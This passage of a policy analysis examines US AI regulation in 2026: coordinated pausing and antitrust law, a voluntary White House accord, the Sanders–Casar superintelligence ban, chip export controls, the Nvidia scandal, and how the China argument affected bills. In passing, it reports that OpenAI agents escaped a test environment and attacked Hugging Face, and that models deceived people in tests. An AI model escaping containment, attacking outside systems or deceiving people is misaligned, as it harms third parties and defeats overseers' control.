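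So the companies have reason to want more than Sacks offered, because each needs to know that the others will slow down, and all need someone to punish a company that breaks the agreement. Leicht and Singer argued that this is why the government would have to write any industry consensus into law, and warned that the risk could remain almost as high if a single major developer refused to take part. Not every frontier company supported the call.

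Researchers had thought about this problem for years. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and that, when one model fails, its developer and the others stop certain work until they have taken adequate precautions. The paper considers four versions, the weakest of which is voluntary and relies on public pressure, while the strongest is required by law. Sacks's suggestion is close to the weakest version.

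### Whether an agreement would be legal

Sacks also wrote that the easiest way for the companies to avoid building superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". But the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and an agreement among the leading AI companies to release better products more slowly could look like a plan to limit output. Corporations face fines of up to $100 million for criminal violations, and customers who sue successfully can collect three times their losses. Felstead concluded in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

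A safety motive does not necessarily make an agreement between competitors legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association whose members had agreed not to compete on price when bidding for work. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected this defence because it amounted to claiming that competition itself was harmful. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. The AI companies would have a better reason than the carmakers, since they would be holding back a product to make it safer, but they would still be competitors agreeing on how fast to innovate.

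Antitrust law generally lets companies share safety research and develop technical standards together. A company can also announce its own policy and hope that others copy it, as Anthropic did with its evaluators, though a plaintiff might cite public promises to match a competitor's pace as evidence of an agreement. A joint limit on the speed of development is much riskier, which is why Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, as Stanciuc reported.

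Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The Justice Department could tell the companies it did not intend to sue, but private plaintiffs still could. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting rule, also lets the president protect companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that serve national defence. The government used this power during the pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies.

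All these routes require the permission that Sacks said the companies did not need. A hostile administration could even use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating, as Leicht and Singer pointed out. Sacks's advice is therefore sound for the first step of Amodei's plan but poor for the second, unless the administration he advises provides the legal protection.

### The White House accord

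On 29 September Trump gathered the heads of the leading technology companies at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported the terms: the companies were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Six companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) described the accord as "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it.

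The accord came close to Amodei's first step. He later wrote that it advocated industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators. It did little for his second step, because audits and board meetings do not limit how fast a company develops AI. It also did not specify what would happen if a company ignored it. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the framework legal force, two weeks after Trump had called the danger a hoax.

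The accord shows that the administration did not think every safety measure helped China. Trump accepted oversight when companies ran it themselves and nobody had to slow down. This position is easier to defend than "whoever wins AI wins", since outside audits probably delay developers by only days. But if the delay is that short, competition with China is no reason for the White House to keep audits voluntary.

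### The Sanders–Casar bill

Six days before the accord, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new department had written safety rules. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that the department would be at Cabinet level, with a board of scientific and technical advisers. Companies would have to submit plans before developing a covered model and get approval before releasing it to the public. The requirement to submit plans matters more for the race, because reviewing them would let the regulator delay research as well as sales.

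The ban would also cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Depending on how the department interpreted these terms, the ban could apply to models that companies were already selling. Models deceived people in tests well before 2026, though none was superintelligent. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, but under a broad reading of "deceive", it could ban the models that researchers would use to find them.

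Sanders cited the company heads' warnings to support the bill. "If the leaders acknowledge they are losing control", he said, it was irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Amodei had made the weaker claim that AI's growing role in its own development, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to control it, and he had ruled out a halt. His call therefore supports rules on frontier AI in general much more than it supports this bill.

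The bill would have the new department work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on one. But American companies would have to stop while negotiations continued. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. He answered that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good reply to Sacks, but it does not address the objection about China.

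A better reply would be that a government has to know how to limit its own companies before it can promise another government that it will. AI Futures Project had made a similar point in August, when it suggested that the United States might start with domestic rules and then try to extend them abroad. But this is a reason to build the capacity to pause, which a country can do without pausing first.

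Other supporters of AI safety asked for less. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards" and did not mention a ban in the statement Roll Call quoted. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit but "a more measured approach" was necessary. Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi. Because Khanna and Steinhauser both centred their proposals on a deal with China, the proposals are less vulnerable to the disarmament argument but more dependent on Beijing.

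The bill had no chance of passing before the election. Johnson had already decided not to take up AI before the House's six-week recess, and the call for a slowdown did not change his mind.

### Speed limits and ceilings

With Congress inactive, Anthropic developed its own proposals. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and voluntarily took further steps, including a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

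In the essay, Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters because the case for continuing at a slower pace depends on AI being safe enough to build at that pace.

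Mowshowitz noted in the same commentary that OpenAI also wanted to pace development. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief scientist had said in September that no laboratory could make models behave as intended well enough to keep scaling them up at full speed.

The effect on the American lead would depend on the kind of limit. With a limit on the speed of development, American companies would keep advancing but gradually lose their lead if China did not slow down. With a limit on what models can do, they would stop when they reached it, perhaps until they could show that their safeguards were adequate. If that took six months, an eight-month lead would fall to two months, although a company that prepared its safeguards in advance would lose much less. Competitors would need legal protection to agree on either kind of limit, and that would have to come from the government, which told them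 to slow down by themselves.

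## Chip export controls, where China hawks want more regulation

David Sacks and Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, both want the United States to win the AI race. Sacks concludes that the government should leave AI developers alone, while Banks wants Congress to bar Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, from selling its best products to China. "When you're in a war, you don't give your enemy your best weapons," Banks said in June 2026, in an article his office republished as *JUST IN* (2026).

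Banks accepts premises 1 and 2 of the disarmament argument, that the American lead is valuable and that it is small enough to lose. He uses them to argue for controls that would mean licences, federal inspections and lost sales, much the same burdens that opponents of AI safety rules warn about.

### How the controls work

A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to send certain chips to certain countries. BIS decides which chips count mainly by a performance score, which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, above the main threshold of 4,800. The rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because TSMC uses American software and machines.

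The score matters a lot for training. At 40% of their top speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips would take about 290 days to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations. The same number of H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, would take more than five years. But the H20's fast memory makes it good at running models, which developers now do a lot during reinforcement learning as well as after training.

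AI chips are also scarce because only a few companies can make them and the special memory they need is in short supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A chip that goes to China may therefore be one an American laboratory would have bought.

Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, roughly the ratio Parrack estimates. If China bought one unit that would otherwise have gone to Americans, the ratio would fall from 9:1 to 4:1. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, as Astral Codex Ten estimates, that sale would eventually shorten the American lead by four to eight months, about as much as the whole measured lead. Even a sale a tenth as large would shorten it by two to five weeks, while reporting and testing rules might shorten it by three to six days. On these rough numbers, someone who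 worries about losing the lead should probably worry more about chip sales than about SB 53.

### From the 2022 rules to those of December 2026

| Date | What the government did | Best Nvidia chip China could legally buy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden required licences for chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly | H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Biden stopped counting the speed of the links | H20 |
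| April 2025 | Trump required licences for the H20 | Nothing comparable |
| July–August 2025 | Trump agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | H20 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Trump allowed H200 sales to approved customers in return for 25% of the proceeds | H200, with a licence |
| November 2026 | BIS restricted the use of overseas data centres by Chinese companies | H200, with a licence |

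Within weeks of the first rules, Nvidia used a gap in them to sell Chinese customers chips that were as fast as the banned ones but had slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips, called H800s, which were legal when they went on sale.

The reversals of 2025 had more to do with trade than with AI. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the H20 ban, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump to lift it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then tied the renewed H20 sales to a deal for Chinese rare-earth magnets. The decision on the H200, whose performance score is nearly seven times the H20's, followed Trump's meeting with Xi in South Korea that October. In January 2026 BIS said it would review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. The ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained.

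Chinese companies could still rent Blackwell chips in other countries, because rules on shipments to China don't cover chips that never enter it. BIS responded in November 2026 with a rule that data centres need a licence for advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. The law firm says the rule took effect on 19 November, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay.

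In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a much broader Biden rule that limited chip exports to most of the world. Eighteen months later it was again requiring licences for exports to friendly countries because of China.

### Deny or sell

Both sides of the dispute over chips claim to be tough on China. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argues that AI helps improve AI, so "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead", as he said in the committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026). He compares advanced chips to weapons, whose export Congress has reviewed since 1976. Americans for Responsible Innovation supported his bill, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared selling China H200 chips to selling North Korea nuclear weapons.

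Sacks and Huang argue that a ban helps Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's CUDA software, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes time and skilled people. If a ban forces Chinese developers to switch, Huawei gains customers, revenue and a growing stock of software, and may one day compete with Nvidia worldwide. Chinese developers have less reason to switch while they can buy American chips. In July 2025 Lutnick said he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

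This argument is plausible about companies but weak about the Chinese government, which can see the risk of dependence as well as Lutnick can. In 2015, seven years before the American controls, Beijing set targets for making its own chips, and in 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20. The H200 has also sold too poorly in China to create much dependence. Nvidia received licences in May 2026, but H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

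The low sales also weaken the case for banning H200s, since a ban would keep few chips out of China. But many Chinese developers have tried to get better American chips illegally or by renting them, so the low sales don't show that they have lost interest in American chips. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server company Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). One case that month involved $2.5 billion of chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

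Chinese companies want American chips because China makes too few of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells millions of faster ones. He also warned that China was catching up quickly. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. If both figures are about right, smugglers brought in at least two-thirds as many chips in 2024 as Huawei could make in 2025, and the smuggled chips were better.

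The evidence from training also supports denying China chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed repeatedly and gone back to Nvidia's for training. The House committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had used advanced Nvidia chips, according to *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act*. But Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier despite the controls.

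The better policy depends partly on how long the race lasts. If self-improving AI decides it within a few years, Huawei's position in 2035 hardly matters, and denying China chips is the better choice. If the race goes on for decades, China will probably learn to make good chips, and the loss of the Chinese market will have weakened Nvidia. Banks and Mast called the race "indefinite" at their June event, which fits Huang's argument better than their own. Denying China chips can still work in a long race if China also can't get the machines to make them, so controls on those machines may matter more than any list of banned chips.

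### The bills and who voted for them

Banks's GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers first refusal on advanced chips that Nvidia wanted to sell to China. Democrats including Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts supported it, and the Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the NDAA, by 77 to 20. Nvidia led lobbying to remove it and the White House backed the company, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Negotiators dropped it in December 2025 and also left out preemption of state AI laws.

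Three other bills did better in 2026.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Mast (R) in the House, Banks (R) in the Senate | Keep Blackwell-class chips from China for a set period and give Congress more oversight of other sales | House Foreign Affairs, 42–2 |
| Chip Security Act | Bill Huizenga (R) and Bill Foster (D) in the House, Tom Cotton (R) in the Senate | Require exported chips to have a way to verify their location | House Foreign Affairs, 42–0 |
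| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts (R), Jim Risch (R), Chuck Schumer (D) and Andy Kim (D) in the Senate | Press allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China, and apply American controls if they refuse | – |

Only two members voted against OVERWATCH, Republicans Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia. A third Republican, Darrell Issa of California, voted present and warned that "Congress is not a good regulator", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Democrats supported the bill after Mast added a two-year ban on Blackwell sales. Republicans were willing to limit what Trump could sell but not to fault him for earlier sales, and they then defeated a Democratic amendment stating that H200 sales endangered national security.

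Sacks opposed OVERWATCH and endorsed a post complaining that it "handicaps Trump's ability" to position the country against China. Banks presented his version as support for Trump because it would write Trump's own ban on the most advanced chips into law for 18 months, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Both descriptions are accurate. The bill would keep Trump's ban in place, but it would also stop the president from offering to lift the ban in a trade negotiation, which was probably its purpose after the H20 deal.

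The Chip Security Act would give BIS 180 days from enactment to put the bill's main requirements in place, according to Legis1, which counted 17 Republicans and 13 Democrats backing it. The bill would require location checks similar to some that researchers have proposed for an AI agreement with China. A bill by China hawks could therefore produce part of the equipment needed to verify a mutual slowdown, though only for exported American chips.

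Industry groups used the China argument against these bills. In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, urged Congress to keep Cotton's bill out of the NDAA. Roll Call reported that industry lobbyists, with the notable exception of Anthropic, said the chip bills would stifle innovation and hand AI supremacy to competitors. Their objection is somewhat plausible for location tracking, since foreign buyers may not want a chip that reports its location. But some companies supported the tracking bill and denied that it would hurt sales.

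The House passed its NDAA on 22 July by 219 to 206, with only six Democrats in favour, MeriTalk reported. The vote is a poor measure of members' views on chip controls, because the bill covers the whole military. Senate Republicans agreed to put the chip measures in a large package of amendments to the Senate's version, which then stalled until after the elections. Schumer used the delay to accuse Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". The White House replied that it had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

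### The investigation of Nvidia

Tim Scott of South Carolina chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, so he could have stopped the bills again. But on 3 December he endorsed them for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. By then a scandal had made Nvidia hard to defend.

Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips. American authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies, and suspect Megaspeed of helping to get restricted chips into China, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On the day Huang resigned, Speaker Johnson said there was "a developing consensus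 in Congress" for limiting chip exports. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later.

House members questioned Huang in private at the start of December, and he testified publicly before Scott's committee on December 3. Senators wanted to know whether he had knowingly helped anyone divert chips. Nvidia's top lawyer told Congress that the company had agreed to "non-public" conditions so that Chinese regulators would approve an important deal, according to PBS News' *Nvidia and China agreed to ‘non-public’ conditions for key technology, testimony shows* (2026). This complicates the theory that chip sales give the United States power over China, because Beijing evidently had power over Nvidia too.

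Lawmakers also blamed the administration for weak enforcement. Carter's *Senate banking committee subpoenas Howard Lutnick* (2026) reported that Scott's committee had subpoenaed Lutnick and that he had agreed to testify on 17 December. The Commerce Department had issued the November rule on overseas data centres four days after Huang resigned. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Agencies rarely say publicly that others wrote their rules, and this announcement came amid reports that Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent disagreed about chip exports.

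Nvidia made some concessions the day before the private interviews began. It said it would require companies that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). It also said it would support efforts in Congress to limit chip transfers.

By 9 December the final House text of the NDAA included all three chip bills, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass them within days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to accept almost anything in the bill because he wanted the military spending. Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported a survey in which 57% supported strict limits on sales of the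 most advanced chips to China and 36% opposed them.

The scandal changed the politics of chip sales more than the evidence about them. It gave Scott and other Republicans a reason to oppose Nvidia without opposing Trump. The smuggling cases and committee votes had come months earlier, and nothing made public by early December showed that Huang's relationship had caused chips to be diverted.

### Export law against an American AI model

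In June 2026, the administration applied the same body of law to AI itself, issuing an order that led Anthropic to take its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline for about two weeks.

Export law is a powerful regulatory tool. BIS can impose a licence requirement by writing to one company, as it did to Nvidia over the H20 chip, without publishing a rule or asking for public comment. The law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company with millions of online customers can't easily tell which of them are foreign, which may be why Anthropic cut off Americans too.

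It was far from clear that export law covered this use of AI. The Biden rule that Trump scrapped put controls on the weights of the most advanced models, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send questions to a computer that Anthropic controls and get answers back. In their August letter, the five Democratic senators asked the administration what its legal authority was, what made a model a security risk, which agencies decided and how a company could appeal, Gioino reported.

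The order briefly kept American models off the market until the government was satisfied, which is what Sacks had warned an "FDA for AI" would do. The administration could defend it as a quick response to a hacking threat, but an unexpected letter gives companies no chance to prepare, as a licensing law with published standards and deadlines would. If delays to American models help Chinese competitors, so do delays caused by orders like this one.

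The White House therefore seems to object less to controlling AI than to laws that limit its own discretion. It opposed OVERWATCH, which would restrict the president's power to approve chip sales, and mandatory testing, which would create duties that a president couldn't waive as a favour or in a trade deal. It kept the power to stop a particular chip or model when it chose.

Export controls are a poor substitute for a safety law even when an administration uses them well. They apply when technology reaches foreigners, so a laboratory needs no licence to let its own American staff use a dangerous model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping from a test environment, an attack that did not depend on a foreign customer receiving anything. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover internal use.

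## How much the China argument changes what Congress passes

Congress enacts about 2% of the bills its members introduce, so most AI bills would fail even if China had no AI industry. This makes the effect of the China argument hard to detect. Suppose that when opponents object that a bill would help China, the bill's chance of passing halves, from 2% to 1%. To detect this reliably, researchers would need roughly 2,300 bills that faced the objection and 2,300 similar ones that didn't, but members of Congress have introduced only hundreds of AI bills.

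Individual cases tell us more, especially those in which a governor or president had to accept or reject a finished bill.

### Four AI bills that reached a decision

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, after a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of a Texas teenager. Melania Trump campaigned for it, both chambers passed it in early 2025, and President Trump signed it that May.

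Civil-liberties groups warned that websites would delete lawful posts to be safe. Hardly anyone warned about China, because the law doesn't affect how companies train models. But the bill had other advantages too. Meta and Google supported it, and by 2025 Cruz chaired the Senate committee that handled it.

California's SB 1047 was much more ambitious. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote it to cover models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors from 2026. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Eight California Democrats in the House, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Governor Gavin Newsom they would support a veto.

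Some investors warned that SB 1047 would help China. The House Democrats worried more about start-ups, open-weight models and the lack of evidence for catastrophic risks. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, in a message that doesn't mention China. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people used the models. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he was thinking about competition, but that could include competition from other states, such as Texas, as well as from China.

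Newsom then asked for advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended that developers publish safety information and report incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Wiener based SB 53 on these recommendations and left out SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and liability rules. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI invoked the space race in asking Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European standards instead.

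Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing an earlier bill by the same author, even though the China argument had grown stronger in the meantime. DeepSeek had released R1, and Trump had made American dominance in AI national policy. The most likely reason Newsom signed is that SB 53 required much less than the earlier bill, although as a likely presidential candidate he also had more reason to defy Washington by then.

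New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. That version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In November, Leading the Future chose the bill's co-author, Alex Bores, as its first target and argued that laws like his would help China win the AI race.

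Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators had agreed to drop the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. She presented the new version as a common standard with California, which answered opponents' complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Opponents often tied that complaint to China, so the China argument may have indirectly helped weaken the act, though ordinary lobbying could explain the same changes.

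### Where the argument decided, narrowed or failed

| Measure | Kind | Did opponents invoke China? | Other obstacles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Audits, shutdown and liability | Some did | Industry, Democrats in Congress, the governor | Vetoed |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Ban on sexual deepfakes | Hardly | Free-speech objections | Became law |
| State-law moratorium, 2025 | Preemption | No, its supporters did | Republican governors, child-safety groups | The Senate struck it |
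| SB 53, 2025 | Reporting | Some did | Few, after Wiener left out the strictest parts | Became law |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Chip export controls | Yes, and so did its supporters | Nvidia, the White House | Negotiators dropped it |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Safety plans and limits on release | Yes | Industry, the governor, Trump's order | Became law in a weaker form |
| Draft order on model reviews, May 2026 | Voluntary testing | Yes, Trump did | Calls from Sacks and executives | Trump signed a narrower version |
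| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025–26 | Mandatory testing | Yes, against such testing in general | The White House, Senate leaders | No floor vote by mid-September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Reporting, audits and preemption | Its sponsors invoked China themselves | State laws, the long recess | In committee in September |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Pause and ban | Yes | Republican leaders, doubts among Democrats | No vote before the election |
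| Local data-centre measures, November 2026 | Limits on construction | Yes, against moratoriums in general | Industry | Voters approved many of them |

None of these cases offers good evidence that the China argument defeated a measure by itself. Trump's refusal to sign the May 2026 order comes closest, since the decision was his alone and he gave China as his reason. But he signed a similar order twelve days later. The argument therefore probably narrowed the policy by helping to cut the government's early access to models from 90 days to 30.

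House Speaker Mike Johnson's decision not to take up AI before the elections is harder to interpret. He told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation", Solender reported. Besides calling the danger a hoax and warning of bankruptcies, Trump claimed in a post the next day that Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, and complained that Google wanted to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. Trump gave so many reasons that nobody can tell which of them would have been enough on its own.

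The China argument failed to protect data centres. Voters approved bans or restrictions on them in at least 38 jurisdictions, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the country's planned growth in data-centre capacity.

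If American computing power would otherwise have doubled, losing 45% of that growth would leave it 55% larger. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, as estimated, the lead would shrink by about six to twelve weeks. Companies could reduce the loss by building elsewhere, as Newton pointed out. Even so, local voters worried about electricity and water may have done more to slow American AI than any state safety law.

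The China argument has been most successful with laws that supporters could present as measures against China. The $280 billion semiconductor and research act of 2022, one of the few big bipartisan laws of recent years, subsidised chip factories partly to compete with China. In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or face a ban, and a version of that bill became law within six weeks. The chip bills of 2026 follow the same pattern.

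### Rival explanations

Each of the other explanations for why AI bills fail makes its own prediction.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee turf | Bills stall when several committees share them, and move when a chair wants them | Take It Down Act | Cruz's own talks on a safety bill stalled |
| Lobbying | The side with most of the industry's support wins | GAIN AI Act | State-law moratorium |
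| Filibuster | Bills win a majority in the Senate but not 60 votes | Perhaps preemption in the NDAA | Most AI bills never reached the Senate floor |
| Presidential veto | Bills the president opposes stall or shrink | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The chip bills in the 2026 NDAA |
| Low salience | Congress acts only on vivid harms or after a crisis | Take It Down Act | The warnings of September 2026 produced no law |
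| Preemption | Both sides accept federal rules but disagree about state laws | FRONTIER Act | Sanders–Casar bill |
| China argument | Bills that would slow American AI fail, and bills against China pass | Sanders–Casar bill | Local data-centre measures |

The predictions overlap. The industry, Trump and people who worry about China usually all oppose a strict bill, so its failure fits the predictions in at least three rows.

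Older technology bills help to separate the effect of the China argument from other explanations, because it played little part in them. In July 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy law by 53 to 2. Speaker Pelosi objected that it would weaken California's protections, and the full House never voted on it. In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 to 3, but House leaders didn't hold a vote. Disputes over preemption and opposition from party leaders were therefore enough to stop popular bills. In May 2023, when the Senate was just starting work on AI, Michigan Public (2023) already described Congress's record on regulating new technology as lacklustre.

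Publicly, the main Senate talks of 2026 also stalled for reasons other than China. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on 11 September that senators disagreed over how far to go. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz said that he and Klobuchar didn't "yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", so his committee could take it up only after the election. Cruz often uses the China argument, and it may have determined how much regulation he would accept, but the missed deadline doesn't show whether it did.

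*Setting the Agenda* (2005), by Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, argued that leaders of the House majority exercise power largely by blocking floor votes on bills that would split their party. On this theory, an opponent of AI rules needs to persuade only the Speaker, rather than 218 members, that a bill would help China, and no recorded vote will show the argument's effect. But a Speaker who wanted to spare his members a choice between Trump and their voters would also block the bill, and could cite China as the reason.

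Research on framing, or how advocates define what an issue is about, suggests the China argument has a modest effect on what Congress passes. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). Policy stayed the same on most of them, money was a poor predictor of who won, and lobbyists rarely managed to redefine a debate. In experiments published in 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that when people hear competing frames, a strong frame sways them more than a weak one, even if they hear the weak one more often. That would make the China argument most effective against a pause and least effective against a duty to report incidents.

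Nobody can show from this record how many votes the China argument changed. Better evidence would be explanations from legislators who switched sides, or private memos from the offices that blocked bills. Even without the argument, Congress probably would not have passed a strict frontier AI law by late 2026, since the other obstacles were large. The argument may have mattered more to mild bills, which needed only a little more support from Republican leaders.

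### The votes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* reported a Senate majority of 56 to 44 and the party's biggest midterm gain there since 1958. Democrats also won their largest House majority since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). By 2 December they had at least 259 House seats, with three races undecided (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*).

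| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 to 262 | None | – |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 1 in 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 to 262 | 28 to 31 | About 1 in 6 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 1 in 4 |

These numbers assume that every member votes and that Democrats stay united, which they may not on a pause. Ending debate takes 60 votes however many senators turn up, but an override takes two-thirds of those voting. If six Republican senators stayed away, an override would take 63 votes, so Democrats would need seven Republicans instead of eleven. A senator who wanted the law but feared Trump could help by missing the override vote.

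Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) explains how this affects the content of a bill. If senators were lined up from the one who most wants AI rules to the one who least wants them, and Democrats filled the first 56 places, the 60th senator would be the fourth Republican and the 67th would be the eleventh. A bill that Trump will sign must satisfy the fourth Republican, but to become law over his veto, a bill must satisfy the eleventh, who wants much weaker rules.

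The veto therefore matters more than the filibuster. If Trump supported a bill, four Republican senators would probably vote for it. With 51 votes, Democrats could abolish the 60-vote requirement, but they would still need 67 to override a veto. Congress has overridden vetoes on only about 7% of the bills that presidents have sent back to it.

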